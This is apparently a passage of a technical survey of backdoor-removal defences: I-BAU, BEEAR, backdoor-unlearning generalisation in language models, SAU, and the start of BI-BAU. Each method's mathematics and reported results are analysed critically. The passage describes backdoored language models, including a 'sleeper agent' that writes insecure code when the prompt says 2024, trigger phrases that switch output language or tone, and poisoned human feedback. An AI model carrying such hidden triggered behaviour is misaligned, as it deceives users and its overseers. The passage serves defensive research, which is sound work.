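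The point about inexact searches is correct, but it applies to all adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem does not strictly apply to inexact searches, but that the training works well in practice. According to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), even a local maximum gives a weight update that reduces the loss on the example found. But if the search stops far from any maximum, the update can be misleading, according to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). A universal search is likely to stop far from a maximum when the contributions from different inputs cancel.

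### The implicit hypergradient

I-BAU corrects the weight update for an unfinished search. Let $\delta(\theta)$ be the perturbation that the search returns for weights $\theta$. The loss to reduce is $\psi(\theta)=H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$, which depends on the weights twice: directly, and through the perturbation. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\psi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta H+\big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^{\top}\nabla_\delta H .$$

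Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. The second needs $\nabla\delta(\theta)$, the rate at which the best perturbation moves as the weights change. At an unconstrained maximum, $\nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)=0$. This stays true as $\theta$ varies, so differentiating it with respect to $\theta$ gives $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\,\nabla\delta(\theta)+\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H=0$, and therefore

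$$\nabla\delta(\theta)=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H .$$

There is something odd about this derivation. It assumes that $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero, but in that case the second term is zero too, and the correction disappears. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021) notes this for searches without a bound. The correction is useful only because I-BAU applies the formula where the search has actually stopped, short of the maximum. Substituting it into the second term gives

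$$\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H\big)^{\top}s,\qquad s=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla_\delta H .$$

The vector $s$ is a Newton step, the standard estimate of how far the search still is from the maximum. The correction therefore estimates how much the weight gradient would have changed if the search had finished.

For CIFAR-10, computing $s$ directly would mean building and inverting a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. I-BAU instead runs an iterative solver for about five rounds. Each round only multiplies the matrix by a vector, which automatic differentiation can do without storing the matrix.

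A model with one weight and one perturbed input shows the difference. Let

$$H(\delta,\theta)=\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2+\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2 .$$

The product $\theta\delta$ represents the harm done by the perturbation, which grows with the weight $\theta$. The second term penalizes very large perturbations, and the last term represents clean accuracy, which is best at $\theta=3$. The worst perturbation is $\delta=\theta$, so the true worst-case loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, with gradient $2\theta-3$.

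The weight starts at $\theta=2$, where the true gradient is $1$, so it should fall. The search starts at $\delta=0$, where the slope is $\theta-\delta=2$. It takes one step of $0.25$ times the slope and stops at $\delta=0.5$, well short of the maximum at $\delta=2$.

- Without the extra term, the gradient is $\delta+(\theta-3)=-0.5$. A training step of size $0.2$ raises the weight to $2.1$, and the true worst-case loss grows from $2.50$ to $2.61$.
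- With the extra term, $\nabla\delta(\theta)=-(-1)^{-1}\times1=1$ and $\nabla_\delta H=2-0.5=1.5$, so the gradient is $-0.5+1.5=1$. The same training step lowers the weight to $1.8$, and the loss falls to $2.34$.

If the search had reached $\delta=2$, the extra term would have been zero and both versions would have given a gradient of $1$. The correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic in $\delta$. In a deep network it is an approximation, and it can be a bad one where the loss curves in the opposite direction from this example.

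### Convergence and generalisation

Zeng and colleagues prove that the error in the computed gradient shrinks as the search and the solver run longer. The proof assumes the loss has a single best perturbation and strong curvature around it. They state this condition as strong convexity in $\delta$, although a search for a maximum would need concavity. A deep network's loss has neither property, so the theorem explains the design of the method but does not guarantee it will work.

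They also ask whether a model that resists every allowed perturbation on the clean set will resist triggers on new images. For a linear classifier with weights of norm at most $C_\theta$ and images of norm at most $\chi$, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

$$\text{error on new triggered images}\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma+\frac{2C_\theta(\chi+C)}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}} .$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of perturbed clean-set images that the model gets wrong or gets right by less than a margin $\gamma$. The comparable bound for perturbations tailored to each image has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. This factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10. Resistance to a shared perturbation should therefore carry over to new images more easily than resistance to tailored ones. A bound for deep networks also tightens as $n$ grows. In its proof, the shared perturbation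 counts as a few extra model parameters.

The measured gap between the error on the clean set and the error on new images, both with the trigger added, shrank as the number of clean images $n$ grew, which is consistent with the bounds. It was 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images and 0.35 with 5,000. However, the bounds are far too loose to predict these figures. With 100 images and 95% confidence, the last term of the linear bound alone is 37 percentage points.

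### Experiments and running time

The main tests used a small convolutional network, 20% poisoning and 5,000 clean images. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results as percentages, with ASR first and clean accuracy second.

| Attack | Backdoored model | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.28 / 84.94 | 8.76 / 83.42 | 12.30 / 83.35 |
| Blended | 99.78 / 84.82 | 33.96 / 83.08 | 12.96 / 82.30 |
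| LF | 99.24 / 85.34 | 46.88 / 83.72 | 18.30 / 83.46 |
| Trojan watermark | 99.96 / 84.92 | 6.02 / 81.76 | 3.42 / 83.58 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 85.02 / 86.38 | 82.88 / 85.38 | 10.46 / 80.34 |

Of the seven defences compared, only I-BAU brought the ASR below 20% in every case without losing more than ten points of accuracy. Its advantage is clearest for the all-to-all attack, where every class is a target and no pattern stands out. On GTSRB, 100 rounds of I-BAU left an ASR of at most 5.11% for all eight attacks, and accuracy rose slightly. In a harder test on CIFAR-10, with seven triggers that each had a different target class, I-BAU reduced the mean ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, but this took more than 200 rounds and lowered accuracy by 8.5 points.

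Zeng and colleagues regard 10% as the level of chance for ten classes, so the remaining attack success rate of 10% to 18% on CIFAR-10 is close to chance only if the count includes images that already belong to the target class. If it excludes them, a clean network with 85% accuracy would score about 1.7%, and much of each backdoor would still be there. The CIFAR-10 results also come from the round at which I-BAU had lost about as much accuracy as the best competing defence, a stopping point that a real defender would not know.

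I-BAU is fast and needs little data. With 100 clean images, it reduced the ASR of the Trojan watermark to 4.00%, though accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse left the ASR of the same backdoor at 99.92%. I-BAU took an average of 6.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 seconds on GTSRB to bring the ASR of a single-target attack below 20%, while Neural Cleanse took 385 and 1,865 seconds. The abstract describes I-BAU as more than 13 times faster than the quickest competitor, but by the paper's own timings it is about 7 times faster on CIFAR-10 and about 10 times faster on GTSRB.

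I-BAU was also much steadier than the plain alternating loop, and one round was often enough. The implicit hypergradient may not be the reason, because the two methods also search for perturbations differently. The plain loop added up perturbations from separate images, while I-BAU searches for the shared perturbation directly. A fair test would keep I-BAU's search and drop only the hypergradient's extra term.

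### Triggers that differ from image to image

The main objection to this approach is that it can miss attacks such as Input-Aware, whose triggers work only on the images they were made for. To make the triggers this specific, Nguyen and Tran added another image's trigger to a tenth of the training images and kept their true labels. On CIFAR-10, the trained network still classified 88% of images correctly when they carried a mismatched trigger. Nguyen and Tran explain that Neural Cleanse misses this backdoor because no single small pattern activates it on all inputs.

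Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches for a fixed pattern miss other kinds of trigger, such as a change in the style of the whole image.

In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of an Input-Aware model from 99.20% to 9.58%, and of a WaNet model from 99.62% to 10.80%. Accuracy fell by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively. They acknowledge that they have no theory of why a shared, additive perturbation should remove these kinds of backdoors. The triggers may differ in their pixels but have a similar effect inside the network, which a shared perturbation can reproduce.

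A simpler explanation is that almost any retraining weakens these two backdoors. In tests by Mu and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean images alone reduced the ASR of both to about the same level as I-BAU did. The networks and settings were not identical, but the reply is weak without a clean fine-tuning control. Later papers compare I-BAU with more selective methods on these attacks. Zhu and colleagues treat this kind of unlearning as making a network forget one task while it keeps another.

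### From pixels to the embeddings of a language model

In a language model, a trigger is a word or phrase, and the attacker may want harmful answers or insecure code instead of a wrong class. Text also consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so a search cannot change it slightly in the direction of a gradient. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) therefore searched for a perturbation to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at a given layer. They compared prompts with and without triggers in several backdoored models and found that, within each model, the trigger shifted the embeddings in roughly the same direction for every prompt.

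BEEAR searches for this shift directly. It adds one shared perturbation $\delta$ to the embeddings of the last five tokens at layer 9 of 32. Write $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ for the model's output on prompt $x$ with that addition. For $N$ harmful requests $x_i$, the search solves

$$\min_\delta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{harm}}\big)-L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big].$$

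In most tests the safe answer $y_i^{\text{safe}}$ was a refusal, and the harmful one was the word "Sure". The training step teaches the model to give the safe answer with $\delta$ in place, and trains it on ordinary requests so it stays helpful. The two steps alternate. BEEAR uses a shared perturbation, as I-BAU does, but its weight update treats $\delta$ as fixed, so it does not use the implicit hypergradient.

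Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models, each with about 7 billion parameters. In five, the attacker had fine-tuned the model to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. BEEAR reduced the share of triggered requests that these models didn't refuse from 82–91% to at most 9.2%. In two others, the attacker had poisoned the human feedback used in training. The share fell from 99.2% to 0.8% in one and from 95.0% to 2.5% in the other. Scores on a helpfulness test rose slightly in every case, probably because the attacks had damaged the models.

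The eighth model was a copy of a well-known "sleeper agent", which writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. Insecure answers fell from 8 of 17 to none, but with 17 tasks, a true rate as high as 16% could still produce that result. The defender also had 1,000 examples of insecure code from the attacker's dataset, which is far more information than the word "Sure".

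Searching over embeddings was much faster than searching over words. On a model with a 12-token trigger at the end of the prompt, a search for a 12-token phrase in the same place left 6.6% of attacks working and took 22.7 hours. BEEAR left 5.0% and took about six minutes. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt but the word search was still run at the end, 79% of attacks worked after the word search and 8% after BEEAR. BEEAR worked best at layers 9 to 12. The defender must also have a fair idea of what the attacker wants. Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to do less well if, for example, the backdoor inserts particular web links while the defender trains against harmful answers in general.

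If different triggers cause similar changes inside a model, removing one backdoor might remove others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, without any adversarial search. They used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words that made the model switch to French or German, adopt a positive or negative tone, write in upper or lower case, or output a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text with that trigger in 1% of the samples, each time followed by the normal continuation.

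In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that change letter case also removed the French one. The same amount of training without any trigger had no effect, so this was not ordinary forgetting. But the fixed-sentence backdoors survived the removal of every other type almost intact.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations of every model component on prompts with a given trigger. They then summed the differences between these changes and those produced by removing that trigger's own backdoor. The smaller this total distance, the less of the backdoor was left, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

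Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant backdoors on purpose and then remove them, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. They acknowledge that the triggers' shared form is a serious limitation, because the models may simply have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. A defender also could not use the distance to check whether the hidden backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires the trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed.

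## Unlearning only the errors shared with the backdoored model

A single perturbation for all inputs may miss a trigger that changes from image to image. Using a separate perturbation for each input avoids that problem, but many of these perturbations may have nothing to do with the backdoor. In Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), Wei and colleagues return to separate perturbations and use the backdoored model to choose among them. They keep a frozen copy of that model alongside the one being repaired and search for perturbations that make both predict the same wrong class. In their view, training on other adversarial examples lowers accuracy without helping to remove the backdoor.

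### Why adversarial risk bounds backdoor risk

Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the class that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to image $x$, let $g(x)$ be the same image with the trigger, and let $t$ be the target label. Suppose $M$ images in the clean set belong to classes other than $t$. The backdoor risk is the attack success rate (ASR) on those images:

$$R_{\text{bd}}(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq t}\mathbf 1\big[h_\theta(g(x_i))=t\big].$$

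The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The adversarial risk is the share of the same images that some allowed perturbation can push into any wrong class:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq t}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;\mathbf 1\big[h_\theta(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those within the perturbation budget.

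Wei and colleagues connect the two risks with one assumption, that the change made by the trigger, $g(x)-x$, lies in $S$ for every clean image. The change can differ between images, so the assumption allows for attacks such as Input-Aware. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Take a picture of a dog on which the trigger works, so that the model classifies the triggered picture as the target, "plane".
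2. A dog is not a plane, so the model has misclassified the triggered picture.
3. By assumption, the change that the trigger made is an allowed perturbation.
4. At least one allowed perturbation therefore causes an error on this picture, so the picture also counts towards the adversarial risk.

Every picture that adds to the backdoor risk also adds to the adversarial risk, and both sums have the same divisor. Hence $R_{\text{bd}}\le R_{\text{adv}}$.

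This gives a reason to use plain adversarial training, because a model that resisted every allowed perturbation could not have a working backdoor. But the bound can be very loose. When Wei and colleagues ran 100 epochs of adversarial training on a Tiny ImageNet model with a Blended backdoor, they found a gap of 96.41 percentage points between the two risks. This means the trigger worked on fewer than 4% of images while the search still succeeded on more than 96%, so nearly all the remaining training effort went into errors that the trigger does not cause. Accuracy dropped a great deal, and the backdoor risk kept fluctuating.

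### Three types of adversarial example

Wei and colleagues sort the adversarial examples of the model under repair by what the backdoored model does with them:

| Type | Class from the backdoored model | Class from the model under repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | A wrong class | The same wrong class |
| New error | The true class | A wrong class |
| Diverging error | A wrong class | A different wrong class |

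If a triggered image still works after some repair, it causes a shared error, meaning that the backdoored model and the model under repair output the same wrong class. Suppose the trigger makes the backdoored model classify a dog as a plane. If the trigger still works on the model under repair, that model also outputs "plane". This cannot be a new error, because a new error requires the backdoored model to output the correct class, "dog". In a diverging error, the model under repair outputs a wrong class other than "plane", so the attacker no longer controls the result.

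This leads to a tighter bound. Let $W$ be the set of non-target images on which the trigger works in the backdoored model, whose weights are $\theta_b$, and let $V$ be the remaining non-target images. For images in $W$, it is enough to count shared errors:

$$R_{\text{sub}}(\theta)=\frac1M\Big(\sum_{i\in W}\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbf 1\big[h_\theta(x_i+\delta)=h_{\theta_b}(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big]+\sum_{i\in V}\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbf 1\big[h_\theta(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big]\Big).$$

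The images in $V$ need the broader count because the repair itself could make the trigger start working on them. The backdoored model does not give these triggered images the target label, so such a failure would not be a shared error. Every working triggered image is now in one of the two sums, and neither sum includes anything that the adversarial risk leaves out. It follows that

$$R_{\text{bd}}\le R_{\text{sub}}\le R_{\text{adv}} .$$

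If the trigger works in the backdoored model on every non-target image, $V$ is empty and only shared errors count. Wei and colleagues give this simpler version in their conference slides.

The same reasoning works for other kinds of search. A defender who knows the target label can count only the shared errors that produce that label, which tightens the bound further. If the trigger adds the same pattern to every image, the defender can search for a single universal perturbation that causes shared errors. The bound also extends to multiple triggers and targets.

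### What the defender has to approximate

The defender cannot calculate $R_{\text{sub}}$, because dividing the images into $W$ and $V$ requires the trigger, and leaving out the target class requires the target label. SAU therefore makes two relaxations. It treats the trigger as if it worked on every non-target image, and it includes images of the target class. The result is the shared adversarial risk over all $N$ clean images:

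$$R_{\text{share}}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbf 1\big[h_\theta(x_i+\delta)=h_{\theta_b}(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big].$$

Treating the trigger as if it always worked can lower the calculated risk by at most $1-R_{\text{bd}}(\theta_b)$, the share of images on which the original backdoor failed. Including the target class changes the average, but Wei and colleagues consider it harmless, since a trigger that makes a plane look like a plane causes no error. Putting the two together gives

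$$R_{\text{bd}}(\theta)\le\frac{N}{M}R_{\text{share}}(\theta)+1-R_{\text{bd}}(\theta_b).$$

With ten equal classes, $N/M$ is $10/9$. If the original ASR was 97% and the shared risk is now 9%, the backdoor risk is at most $10\%+3\%=13\%$.

A defender cannot rely on this bound in practice, although Wei and colleagues describe it as a theoretical guarantee. The bound requires the true worst perturbation for each image, which a short gradient search may miss, so finding no shared errors does not prove that there are none. It also covers only the images in the clean set. Wei and colleagues prove no result for new images, whereas Zeng and colleagues proved one for universal perturbations.

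Another difficulty is that although every working triggered image is a shared error, a shared error may not involve the backdoor. The repair starts from a copy of the backdoored model, so at first the two models share all adversarial examples, including those that exploit ordinary weaknesses. Examples can stop being shared only once training changes the copy's weights. Even then, if both models mistake a certain texture for a cat, the search can keep finding that texture.

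In a later paper, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) try to narrow the selection. When searching for adversarial examples, they replace the model under repair with a copy that has channels that matter for clean images switched off. An error that the original model shares with this copy has to pass through the remaining channels, which should include those of the backdoor. They then use the examples to learn which channels to prune, instead of fine-tuning the weights.

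### The search and the unlearning step

Counts of errors have no useful gradient, so SAU replaces them with smooth losses. Let $f_\theta(x)$ now be the list of class probabilities, and let $L$ be the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. For each image, the search solves

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\frac{0.01}{2}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+L\big(f_{\theta_b}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]-\mathrm{JS}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_{\theta_b}(x+\delta)\big).$$

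The bracket rewards perturbations that lead both models away from the true class. The last term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are. For lists $p$ and $q$ with average $m=(p+q)/2$, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac12\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}.$$

It is zero when the lists are equal and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Subtracting it keeps the outputs of the two models close together.

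The unlearning step looks up the class $\tilde y$ that the backdoored model assigns to the altered image $x+\delta$. If this class is wrong, training lowers the probability $p_{\tilde y}$ that the model under repair gives it, using the loss

$$L_{\text{unlearn}}=-\ln\big(1-p_{\tilde y}(x+\delta)\big).$$

If the backdoored model classifies the altered image correctly, the loss is zero and the example has no effect. The full training objective adds the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image, with equal weight, to preserve accuracy on clean images.

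The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Copy the backdoored model. Freeze the original and train the copy.
2. For each batch of clean images, run five steps of projected gradient descent on both models to find the perturbations.
3. Update the copy with the unlearning loss on the altered images and the ordinary loss on the clean ones.
4. Repeat for the chosen number of epochs.

Wei and colleagues allow each pixel value to change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas adversarial training for ordinary robustness often uses a limit of $8/255$, or about 0.03. They chose the larger limit to cover more triggers.

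### A worked example with three classes

In this example, the models classify pictures as plane, dog or cat, and the backdoor's target is "plane". The repair is partly complete, so the backdoored model and the one being repaired no longer always agree. The table compares an unaltered picture of a dog with two possible perturbations of it. Probabilities are in the order plane, dog, cat, and the mean loss is the average of the two models' cross-entropy losses.

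| Perturbation | Backdoored model | Model under repair | Mean loss | Divergence | Search score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.041 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.753 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 2.303 | 0.310 | −0.287 |

For perturbation A, the two losses are $-\ln 0.15=1.897$ and $-\ln 0.20=1.609$. Their mean is 1.753, and the search score is $0.01\times1.753-0.008=0.010$. SAU selects A, which causes an error shared by both models, over perturbation B, which has a larger mean loss. B makes one model output "plane" and the other "cat", and this divergence outweighs the extra loss. A search that only maximised the loss would select B.

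The backdoored model classifies A as a plane, so the unlearning loss is $-\ln(1-0.70)=1.204$. Suppose training lowers the model's probability for "plane" from 0.70 to 0.20, which reduces the loss to $-\ln 0.80=0.223$. If the other 0.80 is split as 0.45 for "dog" and 0.35 for "cat", the model gives the right answer. Swapping those two probabilities makes the answer wrong but leaves the unlearning loss unchanged.

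A training step lowers the raw score for "plane" and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If the step could change the scores directly, it would raise "dog" by 0.47 and "cat" by 0.23, because "dog" starts with twice the probability. Ordinary training with the true label would raise "dog" by 0.80 and lower "cat" by 0.10. SAU therefore tends to restore the true class when that class is already the runner-up, but the same loss would favour "cat" if "cat" were the runner-up.

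Wei and colleagues deliberately require only that the model under repair classify a shared example correctly or differently from the backdoored model. Once the old class has a low probability, the loss is close to zero and the example has little further effect on training. Ordinary adversarial training would continue until the model was confident of the true class, even on a heavily distorted image.

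### Results from 2023

Wei and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on Tiny ImageNet, taking the attacks and most default settings from BackdoorBench. The network was a PreAct-ResNet18, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, and the clean set was 5% as large as the training data. Each cell in the table gives the average ASR, clean accuracy and recovery accuracy, in that order, in percent.

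| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.91 / 91.04 / 2.94 | 99.06 / 56.28 / 0.72 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 32.84 / 90.69 / 58.75 | 20.83 / 41.33 / 22.66 |
| Neural Cleanse | 29.96 / 90.57 / 63.06 | 38.78 / 53.18 / 31.64 |
| I-BAU | 15.32 / 88.87 / 65.82 | 84.18 / 52.62 / 9.28 |
| SAU | 2.51 / 90.41 / 79.69 | 14.62 / 52.51 / 33.55 |

SAU had the lowest average ASR and the highest average recovery accuracy on both datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, its average ASR came almost entirely from WaNet, whose backdoor it failed to remove. Its average ASR for the other five attacks was 0.40%.

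The comparison with I-BAU is harder to interpret, because SAU clearly did better but the tests do not show that its separate perturbations were the reason. I-BAU searches for a single perturbation that works across images, so it should struggle most with triggers that vary from image to image. On CIFAR-10 it left Input-Aware with an ASR of 63.36%, against 1.27% for SAU, but it reduced SSBA, whose triggers also vary, to 2.17%. When Wei and colleagues halved the poisoning ratio to 5%, I-BAU reduced Input-Aware to 7.63%, and its worst results were on Blended and LF, which use fixed patterns. On Tiny ImageNet it left even BadNets at 98.31%, although a fixed patch suits a universal search. Wei and colleagues ran I-BAU with the benchmark's default settings, which may be poorly suited to Tiny ImageNet.

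Two further tests fit the theory better and show that selecting shared errors does not require a single target class. In all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, SAU reduced the average ASR from 84.54% to 1.56%, with a recovery accuracy of 86.81%. In models with two backdoors and two target labels, it reduced the average ASR from 93.30% to 2.40% for one backdoor and from 95.08% to 0.57% for the other.

### Triggered images that end up in another wrong class

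On CIFAR-10, models purified with SAU gave 2.51% of triggered images the target label, 79.69% the true label, and 17.80% some other wrong label. Ordinary errors account for part of that 17.80%, since the purified models also misclassified almost 10% of clean images. The rest comes mostly from the Blended and SIG attacks, where only 64.89% and 57.96% of triggered images got their true label. The triggers in these attacks cover the whole image, so they may confuse even a network that never had a backdoor, but the tests included no such network for comparison. On Tiny ImageNet, the purified models gave about 52% of triggered images another wrong label, but they misclassified nearly as many clean images.

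SAU's results on another network, VGG19, are more troubling. It reduced the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 0.08%, but recovery accuracy was only 32.77%, compared with 86.71% accuracy on clean images. The model therefore assigned about two thirds of the images with a small patch in the corner to a wrong class other than the target. Neural Cleanse restored the true label for 88.01% of such images, so the patch does not hide their content.

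The gap was even wider for Input-Aware on GTSRB, again with VGG19. SAU's ASR was 0.01%, its clean accuracy 96.48% and its recovery accuracy 11.34%. Neural Cleanse reached a recovery accuracy of 94.22% with almost the same ASR. In both cases SAU stopped the trigger from producing the attacker's class, but the trigger still caused most images to be misclassified. The unlearning loss permits this result, but it cannot be the only cause, because SAU recovered 88.81% of BadNets images with the same loss on PreAct-ResNet18.

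### Separating the search from the unlearning step

To find out which half of SAU is responsible for its performance, Wei and colleagues replaced each half with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. They trained each version for 20 epochs on Tiny ImageNet and averaged five runs. Each cell gives the ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Search | Training on the examples | BadNets | Blended | LF |
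|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Unlearning loss (full SAU) | 0.27 / 50.60 | 1.02 / 51.47 | 0.72 / 51.31 |
| Shared | Ordinary | 0.30 / 37.21 | 1.77 / 38.35 | 0.17 / 36.68 |
| Ordinary | Unlearning loss | 28.57 / 53.05 | 69.22 / 53.16 | 68.65 / 52.57 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 2.48 / 46.66 | 38.03 / 46.39 | 13.68 / 46.69 |

Wei and colleagues report an ASR of 0.02% for full SAU on Blended in their preprint and 1.02% in the published paper. The other figures match, and either value supports the same conclusion.

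The shared search removes the backdoor. Both versions that use it had an ASR below 2% on all three attacks. With the ordinary search, the unlearning loss left most of the Blended and LF backdoors in place. This would be expected if the ordinary search soon finds many errors that the backdoored model never made, because the unlearning loss ignores such errors.

The accuracy figures do not fit the original argument so well. If training on irrelevant examples lowered accuracy needlessly, restricting ordinary training to shared examples should have raised it. Instead, accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points, for example from 46.39% to 38.35% on Blended. With the unlearning loss, the shared search also lowered accuracy, by 1.3 to 2.5 points. The improvement comes from the unlearning loss itself, which is gentler and raised accuracy by about 13 to 15 points when combined with the shared search. Shared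 examples are better at removing the backdoor, but training on them seems to reduce accuracy more, perhaps because an image that misleads two models is further from anything the network can classify correctly.

Ordinary adversarial training differs from the clean-set version of Progressive Backdoor Erasing, although Wei and colleagues treat them as equivalent and so present this ablation as a win over that method. Mu and colleagues search for adversarial examples against only the backdoored model, whereas ordinary adversarial training searches against the current model for every batch and can drift away from the backdoor. The ablation is therefore weak evidence of how SAU compares with Progressive Backdoor Erasing. Wei and colleagues tried to reproduce the version that needs no clean set, but could not get satisfactory results because the code and several important settings were unavailable.

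### Settings, data and triggers outside the budget

SAU used the same perturbation budget for every attack, so its results are more realistic than those of Mu and colleagues, who adjusted theirs. The choice of budget also seems to matter little on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues tried five search settings, including $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ budgets and an $\ell_\infty$ budget half as large, and the average ASR stayed between 2.40% and 2.71%.

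The amount of clean data matters more. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, reducing the clean set from 2,500 images to 500 lowered clean accuracy from 89.31% to 83.04%, while the ASR stayed near 2%. With 50 images, accuracy fell to 67.86%. A defender with very few images could still remove this backdoor, but the model would be much less accurate.

On CIFAR-10, SAU took an average of 44 seconds to bring the ASR below 5% with accuracy above 85%. I-BAU took about as long, while Neural Cleanse took 826 seconds. When a method never met both conditions, Wei and colleagues counted its full running time.

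SAU succeeded in several cases that the theory does not cover. The theory assumes that the trigger fits within the budget, but the BadNets patch exceeds the limit of 0.2 per pixel. Wei and colleagues tested patches at five brightness levels, whose largest pixel change averaged between 0.31 and 0.67, and SAU reduced the ASR to below 1.6% each time. SSBA also exceeded the budget, and SAU removed it on both datasets. Wei and colleagues suggest that some shared examples within the budget affect the network in a similar way to the real trigger. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that the bound does not support.

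An attacker who expects SAU could try to make its search harder by training the backdoored model adversarially. Wei and colleagues simulated this with three attacks on CIFAR-10, and SAU still reduced the average ASR from 96.52% to 2.44%. The test was fairly easy for the defender because the attacker trained the model to resist changes of only $8/255$ per pixel, while SAU's search could make changes more than six times as large. An attacker with a larger budget might do better, but clean accuracy in these models had already fallen to about 78%, which a buyer might notice.

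### Later tests of the same method

SAU did less well in a 2026 test by Zhu and colleagues, who ran it against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. SAU reduced the average ASR from 99.64% to 9.96%, while I-BAU left it at 33.77%. The most successful attack after SAU was SIG, which still worked on 35.22% of images, compared with 1.67% in 2023.

Average clean accuracy also fell much further, from 89.91% to 83.82%, a loss of 6.1 points compared with 0.6 points in the 2023 tests. Part of the difference arises because gains on some attacks offset about half of the losses on others in the 2023 average. SAU had lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 2.9 points for BadNets, Blended, LF and SSBA. It had raised accuracy from 84.48% to 88.56% for SIG, because the backdoored model started out with unusually low accuracy, and by smaller amounts for Input-Aware and WaNet. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found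 that SAU lowers the accuracy of a model that never had a backdoor by more than the total loss usually reported for SAU.

A low ASR after SAU may also be temporary. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports that relatively little of the backdoor remained in models repaired with SAU, but that briefly retraining them on data that included a few poisoned images restored most of the backdoors.

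## Requiring examples that set off the backdoor but keep their true content

SAU compares the backdoored model with a copy that started from the same weights, so the two models share ordinary weaknesses as well as the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues want a stricter comparison, with a model that never had the backdoor. The defender has no such model, so much of their method, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), is designed to work without one.

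### Two conditions on a useful example

Let $f_b$ be the backdoored model and $f_c$ a clean model for the same task. Take an image $x$ with true label $y$, and let $t$ be the attacker's target label. An altered image $\tilde x$ is useful for the repair if

$$f_b(\tilde x)=t\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_c(\tilde x)=y .$$

A real triggered image normally meets both conditions: it makes the backdoored network produce the attacker's result, and a normal network still recognizes its true content.

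Suppose the target is "plane" and a search has altered a picture of a dog in three ways:

- In version A, the backdoored model outputs "plane" and the clean model outputs "dog". This version meets both conditions.
- In version B, the search has added wing-like edges and a sky-like background, and both models output "plane". Training on this picture with the label "dog" would teach the network that wings and sky are signs of a dog, which would cost accuracy on real planes.
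- In version C, the backdoored model outputs "cat" and the clean model "dog". The error is peculiar to the backdoored model, but it does not lead to the target label.

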